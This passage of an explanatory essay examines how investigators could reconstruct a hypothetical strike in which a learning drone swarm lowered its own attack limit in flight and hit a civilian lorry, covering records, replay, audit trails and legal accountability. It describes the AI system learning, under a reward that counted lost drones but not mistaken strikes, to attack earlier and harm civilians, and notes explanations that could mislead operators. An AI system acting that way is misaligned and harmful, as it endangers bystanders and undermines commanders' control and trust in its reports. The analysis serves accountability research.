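The limit may already have fallen by 14:03, so that the drone attacked the lorry at a rating of only 88%. In that case the swarm learned the harmful behaviour after approval. But the limit may still have been 95%, with the model rating the lorry at 97%. The approved version would then have made the same mistake, and the original tests missed it. If the camera image survives, investigators can run the fixed model on it and probably settle the question. If the recognition weights had also been changing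 and nobody saved them, investigators couldn't calculate the drone's rating even with the image.

Investigators also need a record of the messages the drone received, because a warning from another drone may have raised the lorry's threat score. A list of messages sent is not enough, since jamming may have blocked some of them. The order of arrival matters too, because a learning rule can give different results when the same events arrive in a different order. If one sending drone's clock is three seconds fast, timestamps can reverse the order of two messages that arrive two seconds apart. The receiving drone can avoid this by numbering messages as they arrive.

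With a record of the updates, investigators can see how the limit reached 85%. The drone may have learned from its own experience, merged a neighbour's update or accepted one that an enemy had corrupted. Without that record, they may know which version the drone was running when it attacked the lorry but not which other drones have the same fault.

Random choices can make a correct replay look wrong. Suppose a drone attacked in a situation where its policy attacks with a probability of 2%. A single replay with fresh random numbers will most likely end without an attack. Replays can also differ without deliberate randomness, because computers round their results, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Such differences can grow over thousands of updates. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a position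 paper on investigating AI systems, therefore advises investigators to preserve the whole context in which a model ran, including its settings and random seed (the number from which software generates its random choices).

Finally, investigators need to know which orders were in force. If the operator removed the lorry's road from the search area at 14:01, but the record shows only what the operator sent, investigators can't tell whether the drone never received the new boundary or received it but didn't apply it.

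### Five gigabytes and a jammed link

Saving the model weights periodically takes little space. If each of 50 drones saves ten versions of a 10-megabyte model, the total is 5 gigabytes. That model size is realistic, since Ultralytics lists the recognition model that Scaleout uses most at about 10.7 megabytes. Sensor data takes much more space. If each drone records an assumed one megabyte of compressed video per second, the 50 drones would produce 180 gigabytes in an hour.

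Saving ten versions an hour leaves gaps of six minutes, however, and a drone that updates its weights 50 times a second makes 18,000 updates in each gap. Saving a full copy after every update would take 90,000 gigabytes an hour for the swarm. If the design allowed only 1% of the weights to change, saving just those would take 900 gigabytes an hour. Engineers could also save occasional versions along with everything needed to recompute the updates between them, but then one missing message or random number could make the recomputed weights wrong.

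Sending the records is harder than storing them. At one megabit per second, 5 gigabytes takes about 11 hours. If jamming cuts the link to 10 kilobits per second, a single 10-megabyte version takes more than two hours. Records that stay on board are lost if the drone is destroyed, and a drone that attacks by exploding against its target destroys its own record of the decision.

Aircraft have recorders built to survive crashes, and *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) proposes a similar "ethical black box" for every robot. It would keep only the most recent data. According to the paper, aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's may keep as little as 30 seconds. A 30-second recording might cover the drone's final approach to the lorry but not the loss that made it lower its limit, which may have happened an hour earlier or on another mission.

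*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes a draft standard for recording a robot's sensor data, movements and control decisions. These records could be enough to replay what a robot with fixed software did. A learning drone would also have to record its changing weights and the events that changed them.

### Ways to preserve the record

One remedy is a signed version history. Each entry contains a hash of the new weights, the time and a hash of the previous entry, and the drone signs it with a secret key. If somebody alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. But if somebody deletes the last few entries, the shorter history still looks valid unless another machine holds a hash of a deleted entry. A signature also can't show that the drone recorded everything it should have.

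Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for something stronger, which they call model version attestation. It would link an observed action to the exact model version, settings and surrounding data that produced it, at a verifiable time. They describe this as a missing capability, and they haven't tested their proposed procedure on a set of real investigations.

Neighbouring drones could hold copies of each other's records. If each drone has a 40% chance of being lost and losses are independent, a record kept on three drones has only a 6.4% chance of disappearing. But if the three fly close together and one attack destroys them all, the chance is still 40%. Copies on distant drones are safer, though sending them takes more radio time and may expose the sender. Full copies are impractical over a jammed link, but a 256-bit hash takes a small fraction of a second to send, even at 10 kilobits per second.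 The hash can't restore lost weights, but it can be used to check whether a file recovered later is the right one.

When a swarm reconnects, it has to prioritize what it sends. In Scaleout's ground test, critical alerts went first, then model updates, then routine telemetry. That order makes sense for running a mission, but an investigator would want the hash and the record of any attack sent early, in case the link fails again. Each drone should also save its current model before merging it with the others, because the merge may overwrite the weights it used in the attack.

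A military could also keep a working test copy of every version that used force. Even if part of the original input is lost, engineers can run that copy on thousands of similar scenes and measure how often it attacks lorries. The results are evidence of how that version generally behaves, but not of how it reached the decision at 14:03.

### Claims of a complete audit trail

Scaleout advertises an "immutable audit trail across the fleet" in its sales brochure. It says the system records training metrics, each node's state and the origin of every model version, including a hash of the training software. *Scaleout Systems AB*, a profile on the website of the Swedish defence industry association SOFF, repeats the claim for "every node". These records would help investigators work out which version a drone had received and how engineers had trained it. The brochure doesn't list the camera images,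 messages, random choices or orders needed to replay an attack.

Scaleout's brochure also says that raw data never leaves the device and that a drone without a signal continues to learn. If the enemy destroys that drone before it reconnects, the data that shaped the last version of its model may be gone, and the unalterable record won't contain any updates the drone hadn't sent. The company offers cryptographic signing of models only "at enterprise tier", so a customer may have an audit trail without signed models.

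Neither page reports a test in which outsiders used the trail to reconstruct a decision. In a convincing test, an independent team would pick a decision at random, remove one of the drones and try to reproduce what that drone did from the remaining records.

An audit record must meet stricter requirements than an ordinary log. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires records that are complete by design, reveal tampering and remain useful when an investigator can reach only part of the system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the layer that coordinates several AI agents responsible for keeping records consistent across them. A swarm split by a ridge may have no such layer until the groups reconnect. Even a perfect record is only material for an audit. *Never compromise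 with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, emphasises that an institution still has to define the audit's scope, authority and independence.

What investigators can conclude depends on their access to the system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish between people who hold the weights and training data, people who have only the operating records, and people who can observe only behaviour. For a swarm, these might be the developer, the military and an outside body examining wreckage. The developer could make the strongest claims about what caused a decision but may also have the most to lose from them. Outsiders often lack even basic facts, since public information doesn't always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

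Witnesses can supply some of the information missing from a machine's record. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, staged an accident with a wearable robot and had volunteer investigators combine interviews with the robot's data. After a drone strike on a lorry, people on the ground could say what it was carrying and whether soldiers were nearby, but not what limit the drone was using.

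### What a replay can explain

A successful replay shows that the software rated the lorry at 88%, above the 85% threshold, and therefore attacked. It doesn't show why the lorry received that rating. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) predicted that a record of a robot's internal states would reveal "exactly why" it made a wrong decision. The proposal concerned robots with a separate component for ethical reasoning, and it is plausible if that component follows readable rules. But a neural network's internal states are thousands of numbers, and recording them all doesn't explain what they mean.

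Investigators can still establish whether learning made a difference, by putting the approved parts back one at a time. Suppose now that the recognition model had been learning as well as the limit:

| Recognition model | Rating of the lorry | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 80% | 95% | No attack |
| Approved | 80% | 85% | No attack |
| Learned | 88% | 95% | No attack |
| Learned | 88% | 85% | Attack |

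Neither change alone would have caused the attack, so a reviewer who tested each one separately on this image would have seen no attack. This comparison is probably the most useful evidence a replay can give, and it requires both versions and the original image.

Investigators can hide parts of the image to find out what the model responded to. If covering a stack of tyres on the lorry lowers its rating from 88% to 55%, the model may have learned to treat tyres as a sign of a disguised tank. But a picture with a blank patch is unlike the pictures the model trained on, so the patch itself may cause part of the fall.

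Investigators can also look for the experience that caused the change by repeating the learning without one event. If the limit then stays at 95%, that event was necessary. But if either of two losses would have been enough to lower the limit, removing them one at a time makes both look irrelevant. Repeating all the training for a large network takes a lot of computation, so investigators may have to estimate each event's effect instead.

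According to Dehghantanha and Homayoun, tracing a model's behaviour to its training data or internal signals can suggest a cause but does not automatically prove it. In large models, the results are often approximate, depend on assumptions and are hard for others to reproduce. Kwik likewise warns that explanations added to an opaque model may be wrong or misleading. For example, a display that reads "turret detected" could satisfy an operator even if the model had based its rating on the tyres.

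Diplomats have argued over the same distinction. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep draft requirements that autonomous weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In September, Britain said that "traceable" generally refers to reconstructing a system's data and decision logic, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript and not an official record. Britain considered this close to explainability and suggested using only "explainable". Dropping "traceable" could be an important loss for a swarm that learns, because software can offer an explanation of an attack even when nobody has kept the weights needed to check it.

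### Who could have foreseen the attack

Investigators must also establish what each party could have known. *Autonomous Weapons Vs. Humanitarian Law Accountability*, an article from the military technology association AFCEA, lists states, commanders, operators, programmers and manufacturers among those who might be accountable for a violation. When the swarm's behaviour was learned, each of them may have known only some of the relevant facts.

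The developer chose the reward. If the reward subtracted points for lost drones but not for mistaken strikes, a short calculation like the earlier one would have shown that the swarm could gain by attacking sooner. The developer could then have predicted a shift towards earlier attacks, though not the strike on this particular lorry. The developer also decided whether the limit had a fixed minimum.

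A legal reviewer could have known whether the approval covered any learning. If the review considered only the 95% version and nobody arranged another review before the limit could fall, the reviewer or the officials who set the procedure left a gap they could have foreseen.

Whether the commander could have foreseen the attack depends on what others told them. A commander who believed the limit was fixed had little reason to expect an attack at 88%, but one who knew the swarm adjusted its limit after losses, and sent it near a civilian road after several drones had disappeared, had much more reason to expect one. The commander might still have been unable to stop the attack. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that an autonomous military system may act without communications and faster than a commander can intervene.

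Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, can make commanders liable for crimes by forces under their control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that knowing a system's documented abilities doesn't automatically mean that a commander "should have known" what it would do. A fast system may give no warning before it causes harm. The doctrine is also hard to apply to drones because it covers crimes by subordinates, and a drone can't form criminal intent.

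Kwik describes a genuine accident as one that happens despite all feasible precautions, or that nobody could foresee despite due diligence. Once a failure becomes knowable, he argues, the military must take feasible steps to prevent another, so a fifth mistaken attack is harder to excuse as an accident than the first. For a swarm that learns in flight, even the first mistaken attack may not qualify as a genuine accident, because freezing the weights is an obvious precaution and the military would have to show why it wasn't feasible.

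### The responsibility gap and the decision to deploy

Some philosophers think that nobody may be fairly to blame in such cases. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004, writing about machines that learn (Santoni de Sio, 2021). He argued that people deserve blame only for what they can sufficiently control and predict. If a machine acquires new behaviour after it leaves its maker, neither the maker nor the operator meets that condition. Sparrow later applied the argument to autonomous weapons. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that the gap was widening into a "responsibility abyss".

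The main reply is that using the machine is itself a decision. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) concludes that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon can still be blamed if it later kills the wrong person, because the commander could have left it switched off and could foresee that a system acting by itself might make errors.

The disagreement is about how specific the commander's foresight has to be. A commander who knows that a swarm may learn something dangerous can fairly be blamed for taking that risk without good reason. But this general knowledge doesn't show that the commander intended to kill the lorry's driver, or even knew that civilian lorries were at greater risk. The reply therefore supports blame for recklessness or negligence better than guilt for a deliberate killing. It also gives only weak grounds for blaming a junior commander who was falsely assured, on receiving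 the swarm, that its limits were fixed.

It is stronger against the people who chose online learning for the weapon. Matthias thought that society couldn't realistically give up learning machines, but a military doesn't face that choice here, because it can retrain the swarm between flights. If it lets targeting change in flight, it has chosen to make the weapon less predictable in return for faster adaptation.

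Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) takes the stricter view that responsibility can be meaningful only if people have meaningful control over the weapon, so pressing a start button isn't enough. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) goes further and claims to prove that accountability is impossible in some groups of people and AI agents. The proof applies only where its formal conditions hold. A state could also still have to pay for the damage even if no individual deserved blame.

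The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the UN expert group's non-binding December draft, rejects any transfer of responsibility to machines. It also calls for states to ensure that a weapon can't significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". A swarm that lowered its own attack limit would probably conflict with this. Even without a treaty, a state that helped draft those words would find it hard to argue later that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

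Holding the state responsible avoids having to find a guilty individual. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which a state would answer for harm by autonomous weapons even if nobody had committed a crime. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) offers treaty wording for cyber systems with a similar aim. Under that wording, a state would be responsible for harm a system caused within the limits the state had authorised, whether or not a person chose the target. To escape responsibility, the state would have to show both that the system met a minimum score for human control at deployment and that the harmful action fell outside its programmed limits.

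With a learning swarm, a state could use this exception to escape responsibility for the results of learning it had permitted. It could argue that the approved limit was 95%, so the attack at 88% fell outside it. To prevent this, the wording would need to treat whatever a swarm learns as authorised if the state authorised the learning. The exception's burden of proof, however, would help when records are lost. A state that couldn't produce the weights and the image from 14:03 couldn't show that the drone had exceeded its limits, so it would remain responsible and would have a reason to preserve such records next time.
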